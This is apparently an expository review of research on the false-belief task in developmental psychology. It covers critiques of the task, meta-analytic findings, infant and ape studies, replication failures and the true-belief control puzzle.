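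Barreau and Morton tried to get the child's first belief into lasting memory by ending one event before starting the next. The experimenter asked what was in the tube, emptied the hidden contents into a bag, showed the child the empty tube and put it away. The child found out only afterwards that the bag held marbles. Children were better at recalling what they had thought was in the tube than what they had thought was in the bag. This fits the memory account, but the tube was empty when the experimenter asked about the earlier belief, so the child had no real contents to name instead. The experiment shows that three-year-olds can report a past false belief under favourable conditions, but not that memory is what usually stops them.

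### How the equation spread

By the early 1990s, some leading researchers were writing as if children came to understand belief at the age when they pass these tasks. Alison Gopnik wrote in *How we know our minds* (1993) that at about four there is "an important developmental shift to a representational model of the mind". Wimmer and Weichbold (1994, quoted in Bloom and German) wrote that "not until the age of about 4 years do children become able" to attribute beliefs to themselves and others. Leslie (2005) later called it the field's "central dogma" that a child attributes beliefs only once she passes the standard task and lacks the concept until then.

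Wimmer and Weichbold also argued that autistic people's failures "speak for the validity of the false belief task", because social and communicative impairments are part of the definition of autism. But Baron-Cohen and colleagues had already used the task to show what was wrong in autism, so the task and the account of autism were now being used to support each other. This is not always a fallacy, since on Cronbach and Meehl's view a test and a theory gain credibility together. But it requires independent evidence, such as a prediction about autistic children that could have turned out false.

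The task was also convenient, since it takes two dolls and a few minutes and gives a clear pass or fail. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, collected 77 reports with usable results, only eleven of them from before 1990. Their search ended in January 1998 and, as they later realised, missed several studies. Bloom and German counted 19 articles on the task published by 2000 in the journal *Cognition* alone. Psychologists used the task to measure whether children gain from family talk about feelings, from pretend play or from having siblings. Wellman and colleagues wrote that performance on it "has come to serve as a marker for mentalistic understanding of persons more generally", and described it as a "so-called 'definitive' test".

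These few quotations, mostly chosen by critics, are thin evidence that a whole field changed its beliefs, because they cannot show what the hundreds of people who used the task thought. Leslie, who coined the term "central dogma", opposed the view it names and had argued for twenty years that the concept of belief develops much earlier. Gopnik and Wimmer were writing specifically about belief, and Wellman and colleagues state explicitly that the claim was never that young children "know nothing of mental states". Probably few psychologists would have agreed that Theory of Mind is whatever the false-belief task measures.

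The evidence about practice is better. If a researcher asks whether older siblings speed up the growth of Theory of Mind, and measures only where children expect Sally to look, she has defined the ability operationally by that measure. She may hold a much richer view of the ability, but her data do not depend on that view.

### Bloom and German: passing takes more than Theory of Mind

Bloom and German's *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (2000) argued that psychologists should stop using the task to test for Theory of Mind. Their first reason was that a child can have the ability and still fail. They thought the task would be hard even with a shorter story and fewer characters. As Leslie had pointed out, beliefs are supposed to be true, and usually they are. Predicting that people will look for things where they actually are is therefore right most of the time. So even a child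 who knows that beliefs can be false has to override a good rule to predict where Sally will look.

By 2000, many experimenters had made the task easier with simpler questions, memory aids or a less conspicuous marble, and three-year-olds often passed these versions. Gopnik replied that such results showed at best a "fragile and fragmentary" understanding in some three-year-olds under some conditions. Bloom and German accepted that this evidence was not decisive, because easier versions lower the passing age by only six months to a year, and someone who believes that children acquire a new concept at four could change the age to three and a half.

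They therefore relied on tasks that resemble the false-belief task but involve no false belief. In Deborah Zaitchik's false-photograph task, an experimenter photographs a scene and then changes it, and the child has to say what is in the photograph. Three-year-olds fail this task as well as the one with Sally, so their difficulty may not be specific to beliefs.

Perner's theory offers another possible explanation of this result. He held that young children do not yet understand representations of any kind, so they should fail with photographs as well as beliefs. (The task's name is slightly misleading, because the photograph accurately records the earlier scene, while Sally is wrong about the present one.) Bloom and German's stronger evidence is Roth and Leslie's screens task, which has no belief or photograph to interpret. The child sees a marble go into a box that stands next to a basket,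 and a screen then hides all three. In front of the screen, the experimenter sets out a second box and basket, puts another marble in the second box and moves it to the second basket. The child only has to say where the marble behind the screen is, but three-year-olds get this wrong too.

Younger children also do badly when asked where an object would be now if some earlier event had not happened. Like the Sally-Anne task, these problems require the child to set aside a vivid fact and answer from something less vivid. Children might fail the two tasks for different reasons, but we can conclude from the Sally-Anne task that three-year-olds lack the concept of belief only if we have reason to think they could handle the task's other demands, and these results remove that reason.

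Older autistic children, by contrast, pass the photograph and screens tasks but fail the false-belief task. Bloom and German cite Leslie and Thaiss (1992), *Domain specificity in conceptual development*, among others, for this pattern, and conclude that autistic children do have a specific problem with false beliefs. Their argument therefore leaves the 1985 conclusion about autism better supported than the parallel conclusion about three-year-olds.

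The wording of the question also affects whether children pass. Siegal and Beattie suspected that three-year-olds hear "Where will Sally look for her marble?" as "Where will Sally have to look in order to find it?" In 1991 they asked where Sally would look *first*, and three-year-olds tended to pass. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, reports that Surian and Leslie got the same result in 1999, and that a similar change did not help an autistic group. Westra's own explanation is that young children do not expect people's beliefs to be a topic of conversation. If someone asks why Sally opened the cookie jar, adults answer that she wanted a cookie, without adding that she believed there were cookies in it. A child who rarely hears beliefs mentioned will take the experimenter's question to be about something else.

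### Bloom and German: Theory of Mind is more than passing

Their second reason was that people can reason about minds without reasoning about false beliefs. In an experiment by Daniela O'Neill, two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, sometimes with a parent in the room and sometimes without. When the children later asked that parent for help getting the toy, they were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if the parent had been away. Bloom and German took this to show that two-year-olds adjust to what other people know.

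A sceptic could explain O'Neill's result with a simpler rule, such as "tell people more when they have just come back", but Bloom and German also cited other evidence. Before the age of two, children join in pretence, copy what an adult was trying to do even when the adult fails, and use a speaker's gaze to work out what a new word refers to. Bloom and German suggested that psychologists might be obsessed with false belief only because young children do well on every other test of Theory of Mind.

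Bloom and German's best argument is a comparison of two groups that fail the false-belief task, typical three-year-olds and older autistic children. The three-year-olds are far better at conversation, at pretending, and at understanding and influencing what other people do. A theory that describes both groups as lacking a Theory of Mind cannot explain this difference. Bloom and German proposed that some autistic people fail because they lack the capacity to acquire a Theory of Mind, while three-year-olds "surely have" one and fail because of task demands, a poor grasp of false belief, or both.

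This argument is persuasive about three-year-olds but less so about autism, because it doesn't account for the autistic people who pass. Bloom and German concede that success, unlike failure, is informative. If so, Bowler's adults had at least the understanding of belief that the task demands, and their social difficulties need some other explanation.

Bloom and German wanted to keep the task. They thought it useful for comparing how hard children find reasoning about beliefs, photographs and drawings, and for studying people with language impairments. But they objected to calling it a test of Theory of Mind, when it "taps one aspect of people's understanding of the minds of others".

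### What 178 studies could settle

Wellman and colleagues replied to the general charge that task demands hide what young children know. Their 77 reports contained 178 studies and 591 separate conditions, a condition being one group of children of similar age doing one version of the task. The main analysis used the 362 best-controlled conditions in which children judged someone else's belief. If *p* is the proportion of correct answers, the line that best fits these results is

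ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. At 44 months the right side is zero, which means children are right half the time. Each year of age multiplies the odds by 2.94, so the formula gives about 75% correct at 56 months and about a third correct at 36 months. Groups younger than about three and a half did significantly worse than chance, and groups older than four did significantly better.

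Many details of the task did not affect children's performance. They did equally well whether the task used a moved object or surprising contents, whether it involved dolls or real people, and whether the experimenter asked where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. They were no better at reporting their own past false beliefs than at judging other people's. Wellman and colleagues treated this agreement as evidence of construct validity, because tasks that differed on the surface and shared only the need to understand belief gave the same developmental curve.

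Other details did matter. The table shows how each would change the score of a group that was otherwise 50% correct at 44 months. The last two rows compare the United States with other countries.

| Feature | Correct at 44 months |
|---|---|
| Someone moves the object in order to trick the character | 66% |
| The child helps to make the change | 66% |
| The object is gone by the time of the question | 68% |
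| The children are Australian | 69% |
| The children are Japanese | 40% |

Stating or picturing the character's belief helped about as much as trickery. Wellman and colleagues reasoned that if task demands were hiding an understanding that three-year-olds already had, removing those demands should help the youngest children most and lift them clearly above chance. But the helpful features raised scores by a similar amount at every age, and even with the best of them combined, the statistical model predicted above-chance performance only from 40 months. Asking where Maxi will look *first*, which had worked so well for Siegal and Beattie, helped only the older children.

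The result of one experiment they discuss is particularly hard to explain by task demands. In a study by John Flavell and others, three-year-olds know that a cup behind a screen is blue. A woman called Ellie, who cannot see it, says she thinks it is white. When asked whether Ellie thinks the cup is white or blue, the children tend to say "blue", even though they could answer correctly by repeating her words. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, a retrospective on the autism study, compares this kind of mistake to predicting that Romeo will not kill himself because Juliet is not really dead.

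The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the idea that three-year-olds fail only because of some clumsy feature of the original story. It is weaker evidence against Bloom and German, who had argued that every false-belief task is hard because it requires the child to reason about a false belief. All 591 conditions share that demand, so comparing them cannot reveal its effect, and children who slowly got better at meeting it would produce the same parallel curves. To tell whether children lack the concept or struggle with the demand, researchers need comparisons with tasks that don't involve beliefs, such as the screens task, and Wellman and colleagues left those out.

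Hardly anyone disagreed with Bloom and German's second reason. Wellman and colleagues said their results supported using the false-belief task as a marker in other research, but warned that it measures "only one narrow aspect of social cognitive development" and recommended a battery of tasks. They also looked at whether the same child gets the same score twice. Within a session, children's answers on two similar stories agreed 84% of the time. Consistency over two or three weeks was less clear. In the one study they describe, of 23 children, only three of eight comparisons reached the usual standard of reliability, although many of the changes were improvements. A single pass or fail is therefore a rough measure of an individual child, even where the averages for large groups are very regular.

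### Explaining a mistake instead of predicting it

Psychologists discussed self-control more than any other task demand. Children who do well on false-belief tasks also tend to do well on tests of self-control, and the obvious explanation was that a child has to resist naming the marble's real location to say that Sally will look in the basket. Perner, Lang and Kloo (2002), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tested this by comparing the usual task with a version in which the character has already made her mistake and the child only has to explain it.

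In their story, identical twins put a ball in a box. One twin goes off for a glass of milk, and the other moves the ball to a second box and then leaves too. When they return, one twin goes to the wrong box. The experimenter asks the child why he is looking there, then asks whether it is because he stayed and played with the ball or because he went to drink his milk. The child no longer has to resist naming the ball's real location. To measure self-control, the experimenters had children sort cards by colour, then sort the same cards by size, shape or number. Many young children keep sorting by colour, even though the experimenter repeats the new rule after each mistake.

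If the link with self-control came from resisting the ball's real location, it should have been weaker for the explanation version. The table gives the correlations with card sorting. The figures in brackets are adjusted for age, verbal ability and answers to the control questions.

| Version of the false-belief task | Experiment 1 (56 children) | Experiment 2 (73 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where the character will look | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.39 (0.14) |
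| Explain why the character looked there | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.42) |

The link was at least as strong for explaining as for predicting. In the second experiment, children also had to press a switch when a yellow square appeared and hold back when a red one did. This is about as pure a test of inhibition as one could give a four-year-old, but children's scores on it were only weakly related to their scores on either false-belief version after the researchers controlled for the same factors.

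Perner and colleagues also addressed earlier reports that children can explain mistakes well before they can predict them. In one study, 15% of children predicted correctly and 67% chose the correct explanation. A child who does not understand belief usually gets the prediction wrong, but can choose the correct one of two explanations half the time by guessing. If 15% of the children understood and the other 85% guessed, 57.5% would choose correctly (15 + 42.5), which accounts for most of the gap. In Perner and colleagues' own experiment, the children who failed to predict seemed to be guessing when they chose between explanations.

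So resisting the real location is probably not the main reason three-year-olds fail, which counts heavily against one popular account of task demands. But the false-belief task may still measure more than Theory of Mind. In the first experiment, scores on it shared about 42% of their variation with scores on a card game that has no people in it. Perner and colleagues listed several theories that could explain this. Children may need self-control before they can think about minds at all, or they may gain self-control by understanding their own minds. The two tasks may also require the same kind of nested rule, such as "if we are playing the size game, then if the card is small it goes here". Depending on which theory is right, the overlap is either part of how Theory of Mind develops or a sign that the test measures something more general.

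Later and larger evidence makes the link look weaker. Westra cites a 2014 meta-analysis by Devine and Hughes that found a correlation of only 0.22 between false-belief scores and self-control, after controlling for age and verbal ability. He also describes a group of adults whose failures immature self-control can't plausibly explain. After a school for children with special needs expanded in Managua in 1977, deaf pupils there created a new sign language, which at first had no signs for mental states. As adults, the first signers systematically failed a nonverbal false-belief task, while people who had learned a later, richer form of the language generally passed. Some years later, after the two groups had mixed, the first signers did much better.

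These adults may not have understood that beliefs can be false until they learned to talk about it, or they may have understood it all along but needed practice talking about it to see what even a wordless test required. In either case, it would be strange to say that people who had made friends and built a language together had no Theory of Mind until their twenties or thirties.

### Several tasks in place of one

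Henry Wellman, who had led the meta-analysis, soon acted on its advice about batteries. He and David Liu published *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2004), which first pooled earlier research comparing different kinds of understanding, such as desires and beliefs, and then gave seven tasks to 75 children aged from nearly three to six and a half. Five kinds of understanding came out in a consistent order, from easiest to hardest:

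1. Two people can want different things.
2. Two people can believe different things about the same situation.
3. Someone who has not seen something may not know about it.
4. Someone can believe something false.
5. Someone can feel one way and show another.

The order in which children pass the tasks separates abilities that the false-belief task tests together. In the task about different beliefs, nobody tells the child which belief is true, so she can attribute a belief to someone without setting aside what she knows. Many children pass this task before they pass a false-belief task. Westra notes that deaf children who learn to sign late go through the same kind of sequence as hearing children, only more slowly, which would be surprising if the order depended on the ages at which hearing children develop some unrelated skill.

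Bloom and German's first objection still applies to the scale, since a task can be harder because it requires more memory or language, or because it requires a more advanced idea. The scale does answer much of their second objection. A three-year-old gets credit for knowing that her friend prefers carrots to cookies and that he cannot know what is in a drawer he has never opened, even if she then says that Sally will look in the box.

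## 2005 to today: infants, apes and the true-belief puzzle

According to the 1978 argument, a correct answer is most informative when it comes from someone thought to lack the ability. Psychologists thought infants and apes lacked it. Then 15-month-olds passed a false-belief task in 2005, and apes passed one in 2016. In both tests, the experimenters asked no questions and recorded only where the infants or apes looked. If infants really understood false beliefs, the Sally-Anne task had failed to detect an ability that children have more than two years before they pass it.

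### Fifteen-month-olds and a slice of watermelon

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, relied on infants' tendency to look longer at unexpected events. They showed 56 infants a stage with a green box and a yellow box. A woman played with a toy, hid it in the green box, and reached into that box twice more, as if for the toy. Then the toy or one of the boxes moved by itself, and an opening in the back wall determined how much of this she saw.

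| Condition | What happens to the toy | What the woman sees | Where she should look |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief, green | It stays in the green box while the yellow box slides closer and back | Everything | Green |
| True belief, yellow | It moves from green to yellow | Everything | Yellow |
| False belief, green | It moves from green to yellow | Nothing | Green |
| False belief, yellow | It moves to yellow, then back to green | Only the first move | Yellow |

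Finally, the woman reached into one of the boxes and held still, and the experimenters timed how long the infant kept looking. Seven infants saw each combination of condition and box. In all four conditions, infants looked longer when she reached into the box where she should not have expected the toy. If her belief had made no difference, a pattern this strong would appear in fewer than one in 10,000 such experiments. Onishi and Baillargeon excluded another 14 infants, mostly for fussing, inattention or extreme looking times.

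Together, the four conditions rule out several simple rules the infants might have followed. Infants who expected her to reach for the toy's real location would have been wrong in both false-belief conditions, and those who expected her to repeat her earlier reaches would have been wrong whenever she had reason to choose the yellow box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds already understand, "at least in a rudimentary and implicit form", that people act on beliefs that may be wrong.

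This conclusion depends on a theory of why infants look longer. Infants aren't answering a question when they look, so without such a theory experimenters can't treat a few extra seconds of looking as a sign of what the infant expected. The usual conclusion about a four-year-old doesn't need one, because a child who points to Sally's basket is answering a question about Sally.

### Apes and a man in a King Kong suit

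In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a different measure, anticipatory looking, which records where a viewer looks before anything has happened there. Forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched films modelled on an earlier test for two-year-olds while an infrared tracker followed their eyes. The researchers gave many of the apes diluted grape juice to sip so that they would keep their heads still.

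To hold the apes' attention, the films showed a fight. Someone in a King Kong suit hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. King Kong then moves to the other haystack, either in front of the man or after the man has left. Before the man comes back, King Kong leaves the scene. The man walks towards the middle, and for 4.5 seconds his gaze and gait don't show which haystack he will choose. In a second film, King Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes, and the man reaches for it.

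| Film | Looked first where the man believed his target was | Looked first at the other place | Looked at neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haystacks (40 apes) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Boxes (30 apes) | 17 | 5 | 8 |

A split as uneven as the one for the haystack film would occur by chance about one time in ten, so that result is weak evidence by itself. The second film's split would occur by chance about one time in sixty, and the combined result for the 29 apes that saw both films about one time in a thousand. Together, the results are reasonable evidence of a real tendency, although about a quarter of the apes looked at neither place.

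Removing King Kong was clever because it left nothing in either haystack to attract the apes' eyes. But it also meant that the man was mistaken in every test film, so there was no true-belief control.

The apes' looks also did not match the choices apes had made in earlier experiments, where they failed false-belief tests that required them to pick a container to get food. Krupenye and colleagues therefore suggested that apes might understand false beliefs only implicitly, or use that understanding less flexibly than people do. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* soon added evidence from apes' actions. In that test, an ape could help a person who was struggling to open a box, and the apes' help depended on whether the person had seen someone move an object out of it.

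### What had the infants passed?

Leslie welcomed the 2005 result. He believed that a specialised mechanism for thinking about minds matures in the first two years of life, and the 15-month-olds in the study seemed to use it. On his account, older children still fail the spoken task because they cannot yet override the assumption that Sally's belief is true. Onishi and Baillargeon similarly supposed that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs, and mainly have to learn which of these leads to which action.

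Leslie supported his view with a comparison to children's knowledge of solid objects. Infants look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another, yet toddlers searching by hand for a hidden object try places it could have reached only by going through a wall. In one study, two-year-olds searched in the wrong place but looked towards the right one when an experimenter wondered aloud where the object was. If knowledge can guide children's eyes before it guides their hands, the gap between the infant tests and the Sally-Anne task is less strange. But the comparison could also count against Leslie, since infants' looking times might indicate less than full understanding in both cases.

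Josef Perner, who had helped invent the original task, and Ted Ruffman replied to Onishi and Baillargeon the same year with two simpler explanations. In the first, the infant's brain registers combinations of a person, an object and a place that occur together. If the woman misses the toy's move to the yellow box, the infant has only seen her with the toy and the green box. When she then reaches into the yellow box, the combination is new and takes longer to process, so the infant looks longer without having expected anything.

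The second explanation is that infants follow the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Onishi and Baillargeon admitted that this would fit their results. They preferred to credit infants with an understanding of belief, partly because in other experiments infants predicted an actor's search even when the actor had not seen the object disappear and had to infer where it was. An understanding of belief would explain all these cases, while a sceptic would need a separate rule for each.

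Leslie asked why evolution would have given infants such a rule, when three-year-olds show no sign of using it in the spoken task. Ruffman and Perner answered that humans might share it with other primates, or that infants might learn it from experience, since they are good at picking up regularities. A three-year-old might follow the rule when looking but use another strategy when answering questions. But an early understanding of belief might also guide her looking and not her answers.

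Perner and Ruffman also had to explain why four-year-olds who pass are not just following the rule too. They answered that the usual conclusion about four-year-olds is justified only because these children succeed "in a variety of belief-inducing situations", which is the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl had asked for.

In 2009, the psychologist Ian Apperly and the philosopher Stephen Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for tracking minds, an early one that is fast and automatic but limited, and a later one that is slower and flexible. The early system tracks what they called registrations, rather than beliefs as such. Roughly, someone registers an object at the place where she last encountered it, and she will act as if it is still there. This is enough to predict the woman's reach for the watermelon. But a registration does not include how a person thinks of an object, so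 the early system should fail when someone mistakes one thing for another.

All sides in this dispute could accept the infant looking-time data. Leslie and Baillargeon kept the traditional meaning of Theory of Mind but took the Sally-Anne task to measure whether a child could cope with the task's demands. Perner and Ruffman kept both the traditional meaning and the traditional test, and reinterpreted the looking-time test. Apperly and Butterfill accepted both tests but divided the construct, so the question of whether an infant has Theory of Mind no longer had a single answer.

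### Penguins and barriers

The accounts make different predictions only about experiments more complicated than the original ones. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded to Perner and Ruffman's demand for variety by testing 18-month-olds on a mistake about identity. The infants saw two toy penguins that looked alike, but only one could be taken apart. A woman regularly hid a key in that one, which she always found in pieces. While she was away, someone put it together and placed it under a transparent cover, then hid the other penguin under an opaque one. When she returned, she should have mistaken the visible penguin for the solid one and reached for the opaque cover. Infants looked longer when she reached for the transparent cover.

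This result is hard to explain with the simple rule, because the woman has not been misled about where she last saw something. It is also hard to explain with Apperly and Butterfill's account, because her mistake is about which penguin she is looking at. A defender of that account could reply that the infants tracked kinds of object ("she expects the solid kind to be in one piece") without understanding that she had confused two particular penguins. That reply could be right, but it shows how hard it is to state a limit on the early system that an experiment could clearly show to be wrong.

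The psychologist Cecilia Heyes offered another explanation, in which the viewer makes no prediction about a person. A viewer might be distracted when the person in the film turns away, miss the object's movement, and so remember the object in its old place. Krupenye and colleagues found that their apes had watched King Kong's movements closely. Heyes then suggested replacing the man with an inanimate object, which should have the same effect if the man only directed the viewer's attention. *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2017) tried this. The apes followed the events but looked ahead much less often, and showed no significant preference for the location that had been correct in the original film.

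Krupenye and colleagues conceded in 2016 that an ape could still have passed by using the "last saw it" rule. Kano (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, addressed this with a barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Some apes had learned from close up that it was opaque, and others that they could see through it. All the apes then watched someone move an object while a man was behind the barrier. Only the apes that had learned it was opaque tended to expect him to search where the object had been.

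Both groups saw the same kind of scene, so they would have looked in the same place if they had relied only on a rule about visible behaviour. The apes must have used their own experience to work out what the man could see. But they could then have applied the rule that he will search where he last saw the object. The experiment is therefore good evidence that apes attribute seeing to others, but weaker evidence that they attribute belief.

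Bennett had raised this difficulty about predicting behaviour without attributing thoughts, and it persisted even though the experiments had become much better. Each experiment ruled out a particular rival explanation, but the choice between beliefs and rules still depends partly on which seems simpler.

### Infants who did not pass again

The debate over what infants' looking behaviour meant assumed that other laboratories could reproduce that behaviour. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, repeated a well-known test in which infants respond by fetching an object. An experimenter puts two unfamiliar objects into separate boxes and leaves. A second person sneaks in and swaps them. The experimenter returns, points to one box and asks the child for the "sefo" in it. If she does not know about the swap, she must want the object now in the other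 box. In the original 2010 study, 17-month-olds mostly fetched that object. When she had watched the swap, they mostly fetched the one in the box she pointed to.

Wenzel and colleagues tested 48 infants of the same age, twice as many as in each of the original experiments, and did not get this result. They also tried the task with three-year-olds, and improved versions of it with two-year-olds. Only adults showed any sign of taking the experimenter's false belief into account. Since older children pass spoken tasks, Wenzel and colleagues suspected that this test may underestimate what children understand.

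Their survey of other tests found mixed results. Several laboratories failed to reproduce the looking-time results, and many failed to reproduce the anticipatory-looking ones, even with adults. A helping task for 18-month-olds, similar to one given to apes, replicated at least in part. In that task, an adult struggles to open an empty box that used to hold a toy. If she didn't see the toy being moved, infants tend to open the box that now holds it. But Beate Priewasser and others had the mistaken adult struggle with a third box that had never held anything. Infants still opened the box with the toy, although her false belief no longer explained why she wanted the third box open. The infants may simply have thought that she wanted the toy and known where it was.

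A manuscript in Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025) describes how widespread the replication problem is. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies, 36 of which used anticipatory looking. Failed and partial replications together outnumbered successful ones. Two laboratories later repeated the test for two-year-olds on which the ape films were modelled. They did not find the effect, even with a large sample and help from some of the original researchers.

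Many participants in these studies did not look ahead even in the introductory films, in which the character knew where the object was. If a child does not anticipate an ordinary search, her looks during the false-belief film can't show whether she tracks beliefs. In some other studies, children anticipated correctly when the character's belief was true and looked at random when it was false. They may have distinguished a character who knew where the object was from one who did not, without working out where the second character wrongly believed it was.

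Baillargeon and others dispute how serious these failures are, because many replications changed the procedure or tested children of a different age. A single failed replication with toddlers also proves little. But dozens of laboratories have replicated the spoken task with little trouble. The infant studies were supposed to overturn the conclusion drawn from that task, and their results are so far too unreliable to do so.

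### ManyBabies 2

A large group of researchers set out to settle the matter together in a project called ManyBabies 2. The group included Baillargeon, Perner, Rakoczy and Victoria Southgate, who led the original anticipatory-looking study. They began by testing whether viewers distinguish a character who knows from one who does not, which is simpler than testing false belief. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) released the results as a preprint, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*.

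In their cartoon, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each of the two lower exits. Four introductory films show the bear following the mouse to its box. In the test film, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches both moves or leaves just after the mouse enters the tunnel and returns once the mouse has settled in the second box. The bear then enters the tunnel and the film freezes for four seconds, while an eye tracker or webcam records which exit the viewer watches.

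Forty-seven laboratories contributed data from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. The estimates in Zimmer's copy of the manuscript imply the following shares of looking time at the exit beside the mouse, excluding looks elsewhere on the screen.

| Group | The bear saw where the mouse went | The bear did not see |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted, but toddlers did the opposite, looking more at the mouse's exit when the bear didn't know where the mouse was. The data were about 21 times as probable under a model with this difference as under one without it, so the difference is hard to dismiss as noise, although the evidence from toddlers' first looks alone was much weaker. Nobody predicted this result or has a good explanation for it.

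Toddlers may not have paid enough attention to the bear. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about two and a half times on average, and toddlers only slightly more than once. But toddlers who checked the bear more often did not anticipate any differently. As a group, the toddlers also looked ahead less accurately with each introductory film, perhaps because they were getting bored. The researchers excluded more than a third of the toddlers they tested.

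The experiment did not test false belief, which the researchers planned to test next with the same films. They warned in advance that a negative result would not show that toddlers fail to keep track of what others know. Still, a carefully designed test with more than five hundred toddlers failed to detect an ability that nearly everyone in the debate thinks they have, whereas researchers had claimed to detect a more advanced one in small looking-time studies. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, drew a similar lesson from a decade of such projects: some infant findings replicate and others do not, and the methods have limitations that "larger samples alone cannot resolve".

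The adults' result is also odd. They favoured the exit beside the empty box even when the bear had never seen the mouse in either box, and so had no false belief that would send it there. They may have looked that way because the mouse had been there earlier, or because they assumed that someone who does not know will go to the wrong place. Schuwerk and colleagues had allowed for the second possibility, which is also at the centre of a dispute about much older children.

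### Children who fail the easy question

Three-year-olds usually pass the true-belief control, in which Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate to the second cupboard. But many four- and five-year-olds, who have begun to pass the false-belief task, fail it, saying he will go to the empty first cupboard. If a child names the empty cupboard whether or not Maxi saw the move, her correct answer to the false-belief question is not good evidence that she considered what he believes.

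William Fabricius, a psychologist at Arizona State University, thinks these children do not yet understand belief, true or false. In 2010 he and three colleagues reported studies of 188 children in which, as he expected, the youngest passed true-belief tasks, four- and five-year-olds did badly, and older children passed. He explains that children answer in three different ways as they grow. At first they say that Maxi will go where the chocolate is. Later they reason from what Maxi can see, which Fabricius calls perceptual access reasoning. Finally they reason about his beliefs, which most children in these studies did not do until after the age of six.

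Perceptual access reasoning has two steps. The child first judges whether someone knows about a thing by whether they can see it, then expects them to get it right if they know and wrong if they do not. Children at this stage do not understand that knowledge lasts once the situation has changed. When Maxi comes back into the room, he cannot see the chocolate through a closed cupboard door. The child concludes that he does not know where it is and will go to the wrong cupboard, even though Maxi watched his mother put it in the right one.

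In the ordinary false-belief story, the same reasoning gives the correct answer. Maxi did not see the move, so he will get it wrong, and the only wrong cupboard is the one where he thinks the chocolate is. Adding a third, empty cupboard distinguishes this reasoning from reasoning about Maxi's belief, because there are then two wrong cupboards.

| Story | Child who answers from reality | Child who thinks "did not see, so will get it wrong" | Child who reasons about belief |
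|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, two cupboards | Second (fails) | First (passes) | First (passes) |
| True belief, two cupboards | Second (passes) | First (fails) | Second (passes) |
| False belief, three cupboards | Second (fails) | First or third | First (passes) |

Suppose half the children in a group reason about belief and half use the rule. With two cupboards, all of them pass, and adding more two-cupboard stories would not reveal the difference. With a third cupboard added, the children using the rule should divide evenly between the two empty cupboards, so a quarter of the whole group will choose the added one. Doubling the share who choose it gives an estimate of how many used the rule.

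Wimmer and Perner's follow-up questions about lying do not solve the problem either, because a child can answer them correctly without thinking about where Maxi believes the chocolate is. The child can reason that Maxi does not know where it is and will therefore get things wrong. When Maxi tries to mislead his brother, he will send him to the chocolate, and when he tries to help his grandfather, he will send him to the empty cupboard.

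The rule also fits all four of Onishi and Baillargeon's conditions. Infants expected the woman to find the toy whenever she had seen its last move, and to choose the other box whenever she had missed it. The rule explains the results from Krupenye and colleagues' films less well, because King Kong was in neither haystack, so a viewer who expected only that the man would get it wrong had no reason to look at one haystack rather than the other.

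### What happened with three boxes

The estimate from three cupboards depends on the risky assumption that children treat both empty ones as possible answers. The story mentions the first cupboard repeatedly, and a child may forget the third, where nothing ever happens. She will then choose the first for lack of an alternative and appear to understand Maxi's belief. But if the experimenter draws attention to the third cupboard, it may distract a child who does understand.

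In later work, Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues found that small changes in procedure greatly affected how well children did with three options. This supports Fabricius's suspicion that a pass in the usual task is fragile, but it also makes the three-cupboard test a poor way to count how many children use the rule. The same problem would arise in any test where experimenters have to make a wrong answer attractive enough for some children to choose it.

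They also had evidence from studies of 580 children aged four to seven. The children did not distinguish characters who had a false belief about where something was from characters who had no belief about it. When children justified correct answers to false-belief questions, they did not mention what the character mistakenly thought. The justifications are the weaker evidence, since adults often leave beliefs out of their explanations too. The first finding is a more serious problem for the view that these children understand false belief, because a character with no idea where an object is should be less predictable than one with a definite wrong idea.

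### An odd thing to ask

Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür accept that children fail the true-belief control but think the question confuses them. The child, the experimenter and Maxi have all just watched someone move the chocolate when the experimenter asks where Maxi will look. A three-year-old simply answers the question. A four-year-old, who has recently grasped that people can see a situation differently, may wonder why an adult would ask something so obvious and decide that there must be a catch, and that perhaps Maxi will not go to the second cupboard.

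The question is not odd in the false-belief story, because Maxi has missed something and the answer takes some thought. On this account, children begin to fail the true-belief test when they begin to pass the false-belief test because both changes come from the same new understanding. In the Göttingen studies, children who did well on false belief tended to do badly on true belief, but Fabricius also predicts this, so the result doesn't favor either account.

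Changing how pointless the question seems while keeping Maxi's belief true can decide the matter. If children lack the idea of belief, this change should make little difference. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür altered the task in this way, and children did much better than on the standard control. This is strong evidence against the claim that four- and five-year-olds are unable to attribute a true belief. But Fabricius tested several explanations of this kind in his 2010 studies and found no support for them. The two groups changed different things about the task, so both sets of results may be sound.

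Some children could also use Fabricius's rule in one situation and reason about belief in another. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür's explanation works well for the true-belief question, which is a strange one to ask. It does not explain why children would treat someone with a false belief like someone with no belief, because the questions about those two cases don't have obvious answers.

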